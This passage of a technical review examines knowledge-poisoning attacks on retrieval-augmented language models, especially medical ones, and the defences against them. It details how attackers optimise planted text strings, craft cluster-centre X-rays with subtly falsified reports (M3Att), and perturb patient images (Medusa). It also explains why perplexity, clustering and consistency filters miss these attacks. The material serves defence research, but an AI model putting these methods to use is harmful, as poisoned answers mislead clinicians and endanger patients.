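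Chang and colleagues then showed that an attacker can overcome the obstacle cheaply. Their attacker plants a single item and cannot see the collection or the models' parameters, but can get the embedding of any text from the embedding model. A search program tries many short strings in front of the planted text, keeps those that bring its embedding closest to that of a chosen question, and generates new candidates from them. Strings of about ten tokens were enough. The rate at which the planted text appeared in the top five results ($k=5$) approached 100% on all 11 collections and with eight embedding models, some of them commercial. On OpenAI's embedding models, the attack cost as little as $0.21 per question. Several defences failed to keep the text out, and adapted versions of the attack reliably bypassed them.

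The result for unprepared text doesn't apply to false medical claims. An instruction to a model is unrelated to drug doses, so the retriever is unlikely to return it for the pharmacist's question. A false statement about the dose is already on topic, and Zou and colleagues' retriever returned about half of the on-topic false statements on Natural Questions, even though these had no special preparation.

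The studies also disagree on how well repeating the question in the planted text works. Zou and Xian report high retrieval rates, whereas Chang and colleagues found only modest gains. Part of the difference may come from the scoring rule, since Zou and Xian ranked by inner product, which hardly penalises the attached text, and Chang and colleagues used cosine similarity, which does. The studies also used different collections and embedding models, so this explanation is a guess. An operator could test it by planting harmless marked passages in a copy of its own index.

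### Keyword search as a defence

All these attacks target dense retrieval, which compares embeddings. BM25, the standard method for keyword search, instead scores a passage by adding up a value for each question word it contains. Rare words count for more, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a match counts for less in a long passage.

In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) found that their planted passages had almost no effect on a system using BM25, even without a defence. The poisoning succeeded on none of the questions when 5% to 20% of the samples were poisoned, and on 1.1% of them when 30% were.

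This doesn't show that keyword search is safe, because the planted passages weren't designed to rank well in it. Kumar and colleagues had a language model rewrite genuine passages by adding invented statements, reversing key facts or inserting faulty reasoning. The rewrites kept the original keywords, so they had no advantage over the originals in keyword matching. An attacker who expects BM25 can repeat the question in the passage, as Zou and colleagues' attacker does, so that the passage contains every word BM25 looks for. BM25 also has no basis for ranking "40 mg" above "400 mg" when the question contains neither. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks may be stronger than their rewrites, and they name a test against PoisonedRAG as the most important next step.

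Combining keyword and embedding search might still help against Chang and colleagues' strings, because a passage would have to rank well in both, and the strings are chosen for their effect on the embedding, not for the words they share with the question. A passage containing the question would probably rank well in both.

### What RAGuard adds for dense retrieval

RAGuard is a defence with two layers. The first trains the dense retriever on triples of a question, a genuine passage and a false rewrite of that passage, and penalises the retriever unless the genuine passage outscores the rewrite by a set margin. With this layer alone, the attack success rate on Natural Questions with 10% poisoning was 7.2%.

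The second layer works on the passages already retrieved. The generator, GPT-4o mini in the main tests, answers once with all $k$ passages and once more with each passage left out. Passage $i$ then gets the score

$$A_i=(1-s_i)+\lambda\max(0,\Delta H_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the similarity between the full answer and the answer without passage $i$, and $\Delta H_i$ is the drop in the model's uncertainty when the passage is gone. The constant $\lambda$, set at 0.5, weights the second term. The software discards the passage with the highest score and generates the final answer from the rest. In every completed test on Natural Questions the attack success rate fell to zero. With $k=5$, each question takes six runs of the generator.

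In the dose example, this should work against a single planted passage that has changed the answer. Leaving out P changes the answer from 400 mg to 40 mg, so P gets a high score. If the attacker has filled all five places, the answer is still 400 mg whichever passage is left out, so all five scores stay low. Discarding one passage would still leave four false ones.

The evidence from medical text is weaker than the zero attack rates on Natural Questions. Kumar and colleagues built a poisoned version of NFCorpus, a medical and scientific search collection, with 3,700 planted passages among 12,344 samples. An analysis with labelled examples found that the change in the answer and the change in uncertainty contain patterns that help to separate planted from genuine passages there, but RAGuard's filter has to work without labels.

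### RAGPart and RAGMask

Some simple filters look for garbled text, because the strings that an optimising attacker adds often make no sense. They measure perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) shows the limits of this check. In Natural Questions, clean documents had a perplexity of 143, and optimised strings aimed at the retriever ANCE raised it to 5,726. Documents with the question inserted scored only 119, so by this measure they looked more normal than the clean ones.

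Their two defences look instead for documents whose high ranking depends on a small part of the text. RAGPart works as follows:

1. The software splits each document into fragments, for example five, and embeds each one separately.
2. It forms every combination of, say, three fragments and averages their embeddings. Five fragments give ten combinations.
3. It searches with each of the ten sets of averages and gets ten lists of top documents.
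4. It passes on the documents that appear on the most lists.

Suppose one fragment of an off-topic document contains the question and scores 0.9, while the other four score 0.1. With inner products, an average that includes the first fragment scores about 0.37, and one without it scores 0.1. A genuine document whose fragments all score 0.5 therefore ranks above the off-topic one on all ten lists. Pathmanathan and colleagues also derived a condition under which the vote holds against one planted document, assuming that a combination is compromised only if it contains at least two poisoned fragments. If two of the five fragments are poisoned, three of the ten combinations are compromised and the vote holds. If three fragments are poisoned, seven combinations are compromised and the vote is no longer guaranteed to hold.

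When a question arrives, RAGMask first retrieves more documents than it needs. It hides a short stretch of each document, such as ten tokens, and recalculates the document's similarity to the question, then repeats this along the whole text. If hiding a stretch lowers the similarity by at least a tolerance $\delta$, RAGMask removes that stretch. It then ranks the trimmed documents again and keeps the highest-ranked ones. RAGMask takes more computation per question than RAGPart, which can do its embedding in advance.

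Pathmanathan and colleagues tested RAGPart and RAGMask on Natural Questions and FiQA, a collection of financial questions, with four retrievers and four attacks. They counted an attack as successful if the retriever returned at least one planted document. Without a defence, the success rate ranged from 10% to 95%. RAGPart, with three of five fragments combined, cut it to between 0 and 14%, and RAGMask cut it to between 0 and 9%.

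Both defences also lost genuine documents. The figures below come from tests on FiQA against an attack in which a language model rewrites the planted document to blend in the question:

| Defence | Questions that returned a planted document | Questions that returned a genuine relevant document |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 74% |
| RAGPart, three of five fragments | 14% | 60% |
| RAGMask, $\delta=0.01$ | 7% | 66% |
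| RAGMask, $\delta=0.05$ | 28% | 73% |
| RAGMask, $\delta=0.1$ | 49% | 74% |

A looser tolerance restores the genuine documents but lets half of the attacks through. RAGPart reduced the share of questions with a genuine document by 16 to 37 percentage points across the retrievers Pathmanathan and colleagues tested. They describe this loss as minimal, which is hard to accept for medicine, because a clinician who doesn't get the right guideline may be no safer than one who gets it alongside a false passage. Neither collection was medical, so the size of the loss on clinical text is unknown.

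The defences also assume that a planted document is off topic and ranks high only because of something the attacker added, which is often untrue in medicine. A false passage about the drug's dose is on topic throughout, so all its fragments resemble the question, and masking affects it much as it affects a genuine passage. Pathmanathan and colleagues concede this, giving the example of a document that places Mount Everest in Spain. They argue that no defence can recognise such a document from its similarity to the question, and suggest either checking at the generation stage or training the retriever on more passages that look relevant but are wrong. The first layer of RAGuard takes the second approach, but its 7.2% is for the kinds of falsehood it was trained on.

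## Planted pairs of medical images and reports

An attacker who plants an image-report pair can alter both the image and the report. If a system ranks pairs by their images alone, the attacker doesn't have to add text to the false report to make it rank highly, so the whole report can read like an ordinary radiology report.

Researchers first tried such attacks on general image collections. In *PoisonedEye*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed a system's answer to a chosen query by planting a single pair, then extended the attack to a whole class of queries. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) describes a similar attack that plants a few pairs, and both papers present their attack as the first of its kind. *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) reports that systems that search pictures of document pages were vulnerable to a single planted image, even one meant to match every query. This universal attack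 failed, however, when the attacker had only black-box access.

Yang and colleagues argue that these general methods work poorly on medical collections, because medical images resemble one another so closely.

### Why one X-ray can match many patients

Radiographers take chest X-rays in a few standard positions, and nearly all the images show the same ribs, heart and lungs. An encoder therefore gives them similar embeddings, which form tight clusters. An ordinary planted X-ray seldom ranks first, because many genuine ones are about as close to any given patient's image. This makes the attack difficult for someone who does not know which patients' images the system will receive.

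A planted image near the centre of a cluster has an advantage over those rivals. Suppose, for simplicity, that an embedding has four numbers. The first represents what all frontal chest X-rays have in common, and the others represent individual peculiarities. The knowledge base holds X-rays at (2, 1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 1, 0), and a new patient's X-ray is at (2, 0, 0, 1). Each stored image has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the patient's. A planted image at (2, 0, 0, 0), which has no peculiarities, has a similarity of 0.89 and ranks first. It would also rank first for another patient whose peculiarities were unlike those in the knowledge base.

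More generally, if any two genuine images $x_i$ and $x_j$ have the same similarity and their peculiarities are unrelated, the centre $c$ satisfies

$$\operatorname{sim}(x_i,c)=\sqrt{\operatorname{sim}(x_i,x_j)}$$

The square root of a number between 0 and 1 is larger than the number, so the centre is closer to every image than the images are to each other. In real archives, however, some patients have an earlier X-ray on file, or anatomy very like someone else's, and these genuine images can still outrank the centre. The attacker's image must also look like a real X-ray, which limits how close to the centre it can get.

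### Images and reports that contradict each other

Zuo and colleagues, whose "semi-open" collection is described above, tested a simpler approach in a framework called MedThreatRAG. Their text attack plants false captions or reports. Their image attack plants synthetic but plausible images to influence what the retriever returns. The third attack, cross-modal conflict injection, plants pairs in which the image and report subtly contradict each other, such as an X-ray showing pneumonia paired with a report of clear lungs.

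The image and report in a conflicting pair must match well enough for the retriever and re-ranker to select the pair and for filters to let it through, but disagree enough to mislead the generator. A knee report attached to a chest X-ray would disagree strongly but would look irrelevant to a question about the lungs. The re-ranker is more likely to keep a report that differs from the image in one finding, because nearly everything else in it is correct.

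The experiments used questions about IU-Xray and MIMIC-CXR images and two generators, LLaVA-Med-1.5, which developers trained for medicine, and Qwen-VL, a general model. Zuo and colleagues ran each attack at two strengths, 15% and 35%. The mixed attack alters images and texts together and is the closest of the three to cross-modal conflict. The figures are F1 scores, in per cent:

| Condition | LLaVA-Med, IU-Xray | LLaVA-Med, MIMIC-CXR | Qwen-VL, IU-Xray | Qwen-VL, MIMIC-CXR |
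|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 58.00 | 88.37 | 53.63 | 75.54 |
| Clean retrieval | 79.02 | 91.45 | 72.46 | 85.98 |
| Text attack, 15% | 60.40 | 92.62 | 66.80 | 80.36 |
| Image attack, 15% | 71.12 | 85.84 | 68.75 | 81.84 |
| Mixed attack, 15% | 59.26 | 80.99 | 65.24 | 78.25 |
| Text attack, 35% | 53.73 | 86.28 | 60.42 | 72.34 |
| Image attack, 35% | 67.17 | 84.22 | 64.14 | 76.54 |
| Mixed attack, 35% | 51.36 | 74.93 | 57.35 | 68.19 |

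LLaVA-Med had the largest loss, falling 27.66 percentage points on IU-Xray, from 79.02 to 51.36, which was below its score with no retrieval. Most of this loss came from the text, since the text attack alone lowered the score by 25.29 points and the image attack alone by 11.85. Zuo and colleagues describe the combined effect as synergistic, but the mixed attack lowered the score by more than the sum of the two separate attacks only for LLaVA-Med on MIMIC-CXR.

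Zuo and colleagues' results do not show that medical training protects a model against planted pairs, although they conclude that Qwen-VL is more vulnerable than LLaVA-Med because it lacks such training. Under the strongest attack on IU-Xray, Qwen-VL lost 15 points and LLaVA-Med lost 28. On MIMIC-CXR, Qwen-VL lost 18 points and LLaVA-Med lost 17. An error in the paper's discussion also affects the conclusion. Zuo and colleagues give LLaVA-Med's score under the strongest mixed attack as 47.08, which is its precision. Its F1 score is 51.36, as their abstract states.

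Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Under the 15% text attack on MIMIC-CXR, LLaVA-Med's precision and recall both rose slightly while its accuracy fell from 89.81% to 81.79%. On a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy can't fall when precision and recall for "yes" both rise, so the three measures were probably not calculated in the same way or on the same answers.

Zuo and colleagues also applied the 15% mixed attack separately to the retriever, the re-ranker and the generator. They concluded that the generator was the weakest part, with an F1 score of 55.15 on IU-Xray against 56.61 and 57.37 for the other two. But the precision and recall they report give the generator an F1 score of about 57.5, the highest of the three. Its accuracy was the lowest, by less than two points.

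Zuo and colleagues call 35% a minimal density. If this is the share of the collection that the attacker alters, the attacker would have to alter about 1,400 of IU-Xray's 3,955 reports, which an outsider could hardly do unnoticed. They also state that a single planted item can steer an answer, but their tables include no test of this.

### Aiming at the centre of a cluster

Yang and colleagues kept the planted share below 1%. Their attack, M3Att, relies on a central image matching many patients, as in the X-ray example. The attacker works from a reference set, the sample of similar images mentioned earlier. This attacker can't see what the retriever returns, so if the sample comes from querying the system, the records would have to leak through the written answers.

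The attack prepares each image as follows:

1. The software sorts the reference images into 40 clusters with K-means, a method that repeatedly assigns each embedding to the nearest cluster centre and then recalculates the centres.
2. In each cluster, it averages the embeddings of the 50 images nearest the centre. This average, $\mu_c$, is the proxy target, which stands in for the images of unknown patients.
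3. It looks through a separate pool of real images for those already close to the target, makes trial changes to a few of them, and keeps the one that moves closest.
4. It then adjusts that image's pixels in many small steps to bring its embedding closer still.

In the last step, the software looks for an image $x$ that solves

$$\max_x\ \operatorname{sim}(f(x),\mu_c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_p|x_p-x_p^{(0)}|\le\epsilon$$

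where $f$ is the image encoder, $x^{(0)}$ is the original picture and $p$ runs over its pixels. The limit $\epsilon$ was 16/255. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel with a grey value of 120 could therefore end up anywhere between 104 and 136. Whenever a step takes a pixel past the limit, the software moves it back. Computer scientists call this method projected gradient descent.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, the black-box version, which has to estimate each step from similarity scores, took about 4.4 minutes per image, or three hours for all 40. It placed planted pairs in the results about as often as the white-box version did. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, by contrast, black-box access was not enough for a universal attack. M3Att has an easier task because it spreads 40 images over 40 clusters instead of trying to match every query with one image.

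In one example from Yang and colleagues, the original image ranked in the top five for about 0.01% of test queries, and the image with altered pixels did so for about 5%. Larger pixel changes helped only up to a point. Adding clusters also had diminishing returns, probably because anatomical views and disease patterns fall into a limited number of types.

Yang and colleagues describe the altered images as clinically indistinguishable from genuine ones, but they tested only the reports with human readers. Limiting the change to each pixel does not guarantee that radiologists would miss it, because they look for faint differences in grey. A change of 16 levels could be visible in a smooth region of the lung even if no one would notice it near a rib.

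### Why a subtle error works better than a gross one

The planted report in M3Att must also be plausible, because generators have learned a good deal of medicine in training and can compare a retrieved report with the patient's image. They may ignore or correct a report that is blatantly wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 rewrite genuine reports, changing only points on which two competent doctors might disagree.

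Some rewrites change the severity, turning a "massive" finding into a "moderate" one or an unremarkable area into a suspicious density. Others replace the diagnosis with one that looks similar on the image and is about as common, such as pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) in place of viral pneumonia. A rewrite can also change the urgency, for instance by postponing an immediate CT scan for six months or adding that the radiologist cannot rule out cancer. Each kind of change can lead to either a missed diagnosis or needless alarm.

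A little probability shows why ambiguity helps the attacker. Let $A$ be the true diagnosis and $B$ the false one. If the model treated the retrieved report as separate evidence, its odds after reading the report would be

$$\frac{P(B\mid\text{image, report})}{P(A\mid\text{image, report})}=L\times\frac{P(B\mid\text{image})}{P(A\mid\text{image})}$$

where $L$ is how many times more likely such a report would be if $B$ were true. Suppose that the image alone makes viral pneumonia 60% likely and pulmonary oedema 40%, and that $L$ is 4. The odds of oedema rise from 0.67 to 2.67, which is a probability of about 73%, and the answer changes. If the image had made $B$ only one-thousandth as likely as $A$, the same report would raise its probability to just 0.4%. Language models don't carry out this calculation explicitly, and the numbers are invented, but a model that weighs evidence at all should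 be easiest to sway where it is already unsure.

This explanation is plausible, but Yang and colleagues didn't test it directly, since none of their experiments compares subtle rewrites with obvious ones. They compared M3Att with LIAR, an earlier text-based attack they adapted to image search, and M3Att lowered scores further in most comparisons. But the two attacks differ in both what they plant and how they get it retrieved, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subtlety.

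The published examples of rewritten reports are milder than the theory might suggest. In one, GPT-5 turned a normal chest report into one with a mildly enlarged heart, slight opacities at the base of both lungs and an unspecified mild bone abnormality. In the other, it kept the serious finding, a fractured venous catheter, but described a normal heart as mildly enlarged. Neither rewrite hides an emergency, and a doctor misled by them would be more likely to order unnecessary tests.

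Yang and colleagues also asked two doctoral students in medicine to find the rewritten texts in pools of 200. The students' average F1 score was 0.49 when 20 of the texts were false and 0.09 when only two were. The lower figure sounds as though they could hardly detect anything, but it partly reflects how rare the false texts were. For example, a reader who flagged 21 texts and caught one of the two false ones would score

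$$F_1=\frac{2\times1}{21+2}\approx0.09$$

even though that reader had found half of them. The difficulty is still real for a hospital, because such a reader raises 20 false alarms for each planted report found. The pools contained texts only, so the test does not show whether a radiologist comparing each report with its image would do better.

### How much M3Att lowered the scores

Yang and colleagues tested M3Att on chest X-rays from IU-Xray and MIMIC-CXR and on three collections of tissue images (CRC100k, MHIST and PCam). They planted 40 pairs, one per cluster. In the main tests the retriever returned only one pair ($k=1$), so the generator had no second report to compare it with.

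The scores for yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and image classification are chance-normalised, meaning that Yang and colleagues rescaled them so that random guessing scores zero:

$$a'=\max\left(0,\ \frac{a-g}{1-g}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the ordinary accuracy, $g$ the accuracy expected from guessing and $a'$ the scaled score. On yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%, an accuracy of 90% becomes a scaled score of 80%. On questions with four options, an accuracy of 70% becomes 60%. The formula turns negative values into zero, so a model with a scaled score of zero did no better than guessing and may have done worse.

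Rescaling makes scores comparable across tasks but also makes the losses look larger. With GPT-4o as generator and CLIP as retriever, the scaled score on yes-or-no questions about IU-Xray fell about 12 points, from 89.64% to 77.88%. Ordinary accuracy fell about six points, from 94.8% to 88.9%.

Yang and colleagues report that M3Att reduced utility, their term for task performance, by 8.78% on average. They do not say whether this drop is in percentage points or relative to the clean score. The table below averages the eleven scores they give for each model, of which seven are chance-normalised and four measure the quality of generated reports. The attack column combines results for two retrievers, CLIP and BGE-VL.

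| Generator | No retrieval | Clean retrieval | M3Att, all questions | M3Att, where a planted pair was retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31 | 65 | 54 | 31 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 53 | 72 | 63 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38 | 57 | 50 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29 | 57 | 47 | 22 |
| LLaVA-Med | 16 | 39 | 31 | 15 |

Based on these averages, the attack lowered scores by about 9 points, so the 8.78% is probably in percentage points. Relative to the clean average of 58, the drop is about 16%.

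All five models still scored higher with the poisoned knowledge base than with no retrieval, because most searches returned a genuine pair. When the search returned a planted pair, scores fell by an average of about 30 points, to roughly the level without retrieval or below it. GPT-5 Chat fell from 72 to 43, ten points below its score without retrieval. Only a subset of the questions brought up a planted pair, and Yang and colleagues do not give clean scores for that subset. If those questions were harder to begin with, the attack did less harm than the last column suggests.

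With CLIP, a planted pair ranked first for 32.56% of IU-Xray queries. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o's score was about 28 points lower when the search returned a planted pair. Multiplying the two figures gives an expected overall loss of about 9 points, fairly close to the observed 12. The average loss therefore depends heavily on how often planted pairs are retrieved, and an attacker who raised that rate could do more damage with the same reports. Yang and colleagues found that planted pairs reached the top five for nearly all queries when the attacker planted 8% of the knowledge base.

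Individual results varied widely:

- GPT-5 Chat barely changed on the IU-Xray yes-or-no questions with BGE-VL, going from 93.90% to 93.54%.
- On the MHIST tissue images with the same retriever, it fell from 69.21% to 48.64%, and GPT-4o fell from 70.20% to 39.00%.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 3.14% to 21.93% on MHIST with CLIP, although the system was under attack.

The rise in Gemini's score may come from the baseline, because the clean scores are averages over retrievers, while each attacked score is for a single retriever. Yang and colleagues give clean scores for a third retriever, SigLIP, on its own. With SigLIP, the average loss was smaller, at 6.8 points for GPT-4o and 5.7 for GPT-5 Chat.

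In an ablation, Yang and colleagues removed one part of M3Att at a time and found that it needs both. In one version, they planted the rewritten reports with unaltered images from near the cluster centres, and the scores recovered because the retriever returned these pairs less often. In the other, they kept the altered images but attached the genuine reports. The scores recovered again, so retrieving another patient's genuine report through a planted image does much less harm than retrieving a false one.

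The main tests retrieved only one pair per query ($k=1$), so they can't show whether retrieving more would make the attack more or less effective. On IU-Xray with CLIP, raising $k$ from 1 to 5 increased the share of queries that returned at least one planted pair from 33% to 76%. But some of the five reports would usually be genuine, and the generator could compare them with the planted ones.

The experiments also favour the attacker in one respect, because the stored images and the patients' images came from the same source. Yang and colleagues took the knowledge base from the training part of each dataset and the questions from the test part. A hospital whose scanners or patients differ from the attacker's reference set might be harder to attack. Yang and colleagues tested only two-dimensional images because they found too few suitable datasets of CT or MRI volumes. The generators date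 from 2025 or earlier, and two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were small, fast models even then.

### Why simple filters miss planted pairs

Yang and colleagues tried seven filters on IU-Xray with the CLIP retriever. The first three work on the knowledge base before any question arrives, and the other four on what the retriever finds. The last two columns give the share of queries for which at least one planted pair came first or reached the top five:

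| Filter | What it removes | Ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 32.56% | 75.87% |
| Image clustering | Images in very dense clusters, and outliers | 30.88% | 72.94% |
| Text clustering | Repetitive or unusual reports | 33.33% | 75.87% |
| Image-text consistency | Pairs whose image and report have dissimilar embeddings | 29.87% | 57.89% |
| Perplexity | Reports with unpredictable wording | 30.72% | 74.13% |
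| Anomaly detection | Items unlike the other top results | 29.56% | 74.13% |
| High-score truncation | Items with unusually high similarity to the query | 25.17% | 70.44% |
| Low-score threshold | Items with low similarity to the query | 32.56% | 73.21% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the attack remained effective under all seven, and most of them hardly changed the figures. The consistency check did better than this conclusion suggests, reducing the top-five rate by 18 points. Truncating high scores reduced the first-place rate the most, by about seven points. Neither would be enough on its own, and the results don't include the number of genuine pairs each filter removed.

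The clustering filters flag images that are too similar to each other or too unusual. A planted image near the centre of a cluster is a typical member of it, so a filter strict enough to remove it would also remove the most typical genuine X-rays. Xian and colleagues' distance filter for text would probably have the same weakness if applied to images, because it rejects items far from the average, and M3Att moves its images towards an average. Clustering the reports doesn't help much either, because genuine radiology reports repeat stock phrases.

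Perplexity filters can catch the garbled strings that some text attacks add, but GPT-5 writes fluent radiology prose. A minimum similarity score can't exclude images that the attacker has altered to score highly. A maximum score can catch some of them, but it may also exclude a genuine earlier X-ray of the same patient, which may be the most useful item in the archive.

The consistency check is the natural defense against a pair whose image and report disagree, but it can miss small changes, which explains why M3Att avoids open conflict. The check compares the embedding of the whole image with that of the whole report. If a rewrite changes "massive" to "moderate" and leaves the other sentences alone, the report's embedding may move very little. *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) demonstrates the same problem on general images. Its attack pairs genuine images with false captions, which matched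 the images almost exactly as well as the clean captions did across several retrievers.

Zuo and colleagues recommend a more specific check, which scores whether the image supports the report's statements and drops pairs with a strong contradiction. They offer it as a guideline and give no results for it. The check could catch a report of clear lungs paired with an X-ray showing pneumonia, if the model doing the checking can read the X-ray. It would have more trouble catching M3Att's rewrites, which remain plausible given the image. A doctor looking at the same picture might also accept "moderate".

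They also suggest perceptual hashing, which gives similar codes to images that look alike. An ordinary hash, as described for documents, changes completely when a single pixel changes, so it can't link an altered image to its original. A perceptual hash might, and this could expose M3Att even though its planted pairs resemble genuine material, because the attack alters a real X-ray and a real report. If the operator holds the original, or can search the public dataset it came from, the software would find two nearly identical X-rays with different reports, and a radiologist could compare them. Yang and colleagues did not test this check, and it would miss a pair built from an X-ray that the operator has no access to.

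## Altered patient images in the question

An attacker who can't add anything to the knowledge base may still influence what the retriever returns by altering the patient's X-ray before the doctor uploads it. The retrieved reports are genuine and accurate, but they describe patients whose X-rays don't resemble this patient's. Vetting the knowledge base can't prevent this, because nothing in it is false.

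### Who could alter the image, and why

The attacker needs access to the digital file before the encoder processes it. Patients have that access if they bring their scans on a disc or upload them through a portal. So does an employee who can write to the imaging archive, or an intruder on the network between the scanner and the archive. The patient cannot change the image if the scanner sends it straight to the archive and the question-answering system reads it from there.

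Shang and colleagues, who developed the Medusa attack, suggest that people might alter images to support claims against hospitals or insurers, but they give no case of anyone doing so. A person could defraud an insurer more simply by submitting someone else's X-ray that really shows pneumonia. That X-ray would convince a radiologist as well as the software, whereas an altered X-ray of healthy lungs still looks healthy to anyone who checks it. Altering pixels is more useful for staging a misdiagnosis, where the image has to look right and the software's answer has to be wrong. Even then, the hospital could expose the fraud if it had kept the original file.

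### How Medusa calculates the change

The attacker in Medusa knows that medical systems often use variants of CLIP for retrieval, but doesn't know which encoder the hospital uses. The attacker therefore alters the image using other models and relies on the alteration also working against the hospital's encoder.

The calculation starts with a score for how well a given change works. The attacker picks several target reports, such as reports of pneumonia, and compares the altered image with these and with the correct report. The score improves as the image moves towards any of the targets and away from the correct report:

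$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(\operatorname{sim}(v,a_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(\operatorname{sim}(v,a_k)/\tau)+\exp(\operatorname{sim}(v,r)/\tau)}$$

Here $v$ is the embedding of the altered image, $a_1,\dots,a_K$ are the embeddings of the target reports, $r$ is the embedding of the correct report, and $\tau$ is 0.07. This is the loss used to train image-text encoders, except that it treats the target reports as the correct matches. Suppose the image has a similarity of 0.50 to a single target report and 0.60 to the correct report. The fraction is then about 0.19 and the loss is 1.64. If the attacker's changes reverse the two similarities, the fraction rises to 0.81 and the loss falls to 0.21.

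Medusa averages this loss over four substitute models, of which three are medical (MGVLA, MedCLIP and LoVT) and one is a general CLIP model. A change that misleads all four is more likely to mislead an unknown encoder than a change fitted to a single model.

An average can still hide disagreement, because a change may work very well on one substitute and badly on another. Medusa therefore adds a penalty borrowed from invariant risk minimisation, a training method that favours patterns which hold in every environment over those that hold in only some. Each substitute counts as an environment. For each one, the software calculates a gradient $g_j$, which shows how the loss would change if the embedding moved slightly in each direction, and penalises gradients that differ from their mean $\bar g$:

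$$\mathcal L_{\text{IRM}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal F|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal F}\lVert g_j-\bar g\rVert^2$$

With two substitutes ($|\mathcal F|=2$) and gradients of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the mean is (0.5, 0.5) and the penalty is 0.5. If both gradients were (0.5, 0.5), the penalty would be zero. Its weight in the total loss is 0.1. The third number in one model's embedding has no particular relation to the third number in another's, and Shang and colleagues do not explain how they make the gradients comparable.

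The software then changes the image in two loops. The inner loop lowers the total loss on some of the substitutes. The outer loop takes the resulting image and adjusts it further on substitutes that the inner loop did not use, which corrects changes that worked only on the first group. Despite their names, the loops run one after the other in the published algorithm. Both use the same update:

$$m\leftarrow\mu m+g,\qquad \delta\leftarrow\operatorname{Proj}_{\epsilon}\big(\delta-\eta\operatorname{sign}(m)\big)$$

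The perturbation $\delta$ is the change to the pixels, and $g$ is now the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$. The running total $m$ includes earlier gradients with weight $\mu$, so that a single odd step does not change the overall direction. Each step moves a pixel by $\eta$, which is one grey level, and $\operatorname{Proj}_\epsilon$ enforces the limit $\epsilon$, as in M3Att.

### What Shang and colleagues tested

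The experiments covered two tasks, writing a report on possible pneumonia and diagnosing oedema. For each task, Shang and colleagues built a knowledge base of 1,000 reports with the condition and 1,000 normal ones. They used three retrievers (PMC-CLIP, MONET and BiomedCLIP), which returned five reports per image, and two seven-billion-parameter generators, the general LLaVA-7B and the medical LLaVA-Med-7B. They attacked 100 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR that the system had classified as normal.

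An attack counted as successful if another language model, DeepSeek, found a definite indication of the target disease in the generated report. On a separate sample of 500 reports, DeepSeek agreed with the majority of three medically trained annotators 96.6% of the time, so its errors probably matter little. But the criterion is lenient. One report that DeepSeek counted as a success diagnoses pneumonia in both lungs but also describes the lungs as clear, which would give a doctor reason to doubt it.

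The table gives success rates in per cent, with LLaVA-Med first and LLaVA second. The left column gives the largest change allowed to any pixel, in grey levels out of 255.

| Limit | Pneumonia, PMC-CLIP | Pneumonia, MONET | Pneumonia, BiomedCLIP | Oedema, PMC-CLIP | Oedema, MONET | Oedema, BiomedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 / 90 | 14 / 19 | 48 / 40 | 83 / 84 | 11 / 17 | 39 / 32 |
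| 4 | 95 / 88 | 35 / 36 | 53 / 45 | 85 / 73 | 24 / 21 | 44 / 39 |
| 8 | 98 / 90 | 63 / 62 | 66 / 57 | 90 / 84 | 52 / 46 | 68 / 61 |
| 16 | 98 / 82 | 57 / 51 | 76 / 75 | 91 / 85 | 61 / 54 | 71 / 64 |
| 32 | 99 / 88 | 87 / 72 | 93 / 87 | 94 / 91 | 73 / 72 | 82 / 87 |

The headline claim of an average above 90% holds only for LLaVA-Med on pneumonia at the largest perturbation, 32 grey levels, where the three retrievers average 93%. The other three combinations of generator and task average 82% to 83% at that size. Across all twelve set-ups, the average is 85% at 32 grey levels, 70% at 8 and 48% at 2. With 100 images per cell, differences of a few points, such as MONET's fall from 63% to 57%, may be chance.

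The attack's success depended more on the retriever than on the generator. PMC-CLIP was misled at every perturbation size, and two older attacks, ENS and SVRE, also succeeded against it at least 80% of the time on the pneumonia task. Shang and colleagues list PMC-CLIP with the same type of image encoder (ViT-B/16) as three of the four substitutes, although they state that the substitutes' architectures are completely different from the retrievers'. MONET, the hardest retriever to mislead, has a different type (ResNet-50). A hospital whose retriever uses an uncommon image encoder may face less risk than the PMC-CLIP results suggest, but three retrievers are too few to establish this.

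Against MONET on the pneumonia task, the older attacks never had a success rate above 10%. The comparison favors Medusa, because the adapted versions of ENS and SVRE only pushed the image away from its correct report, while success required a diagnosis of pneumonia. Medusa's extra components had a smaller effect. At a limit of 8 with LLaVA-Med and MONET, removing the disagreement penalty lowered the success rate from 63% to 58%, and also removing the general CLIP model lowered it to 51%.

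The knowledge bases also helped the attacker, because half the reports in each were of the target disease. Five reports chosen at random would include two or three of these on average. An ordinary archive covers many conditions, so any one of them would make up a smaller share of the reports. All the attacks made healthy patients look ill. Hiding a real pneumothorax could be more dangerous, and these experiments do not show how easy that would be.

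### Do wrong reports produce wrong answers?

Shang and colleagues write that the generator received the retrieved reports together with the "original image". If this means the unaltered X-ray, the wrong answers came from the reports. If it means the altered one, the perturbation may also have contributed directly to the wrong answers.

*HV-Attack* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured retrieval and answers separately on general images, also with a clean knowledge base. On the OK-VQA questions, with a CLIP retriever fine-tuned for the task, the attack reduced the share of questions for which the five retrieved passages included the answer from 75% to 32%. The answer score of the generator, BLIP-2, fell much less, from 41 to 29. On the InfoSeek questions, with a larger CLIP model as the retriever, retrieval fell from 43% to 2% and BLIP-2's correct answers fell from 20% to 3%. A generator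 can compensate for poor retrieval when it learned the answer in training or the picture shows it, but not when it needs a specific fact from the collection.

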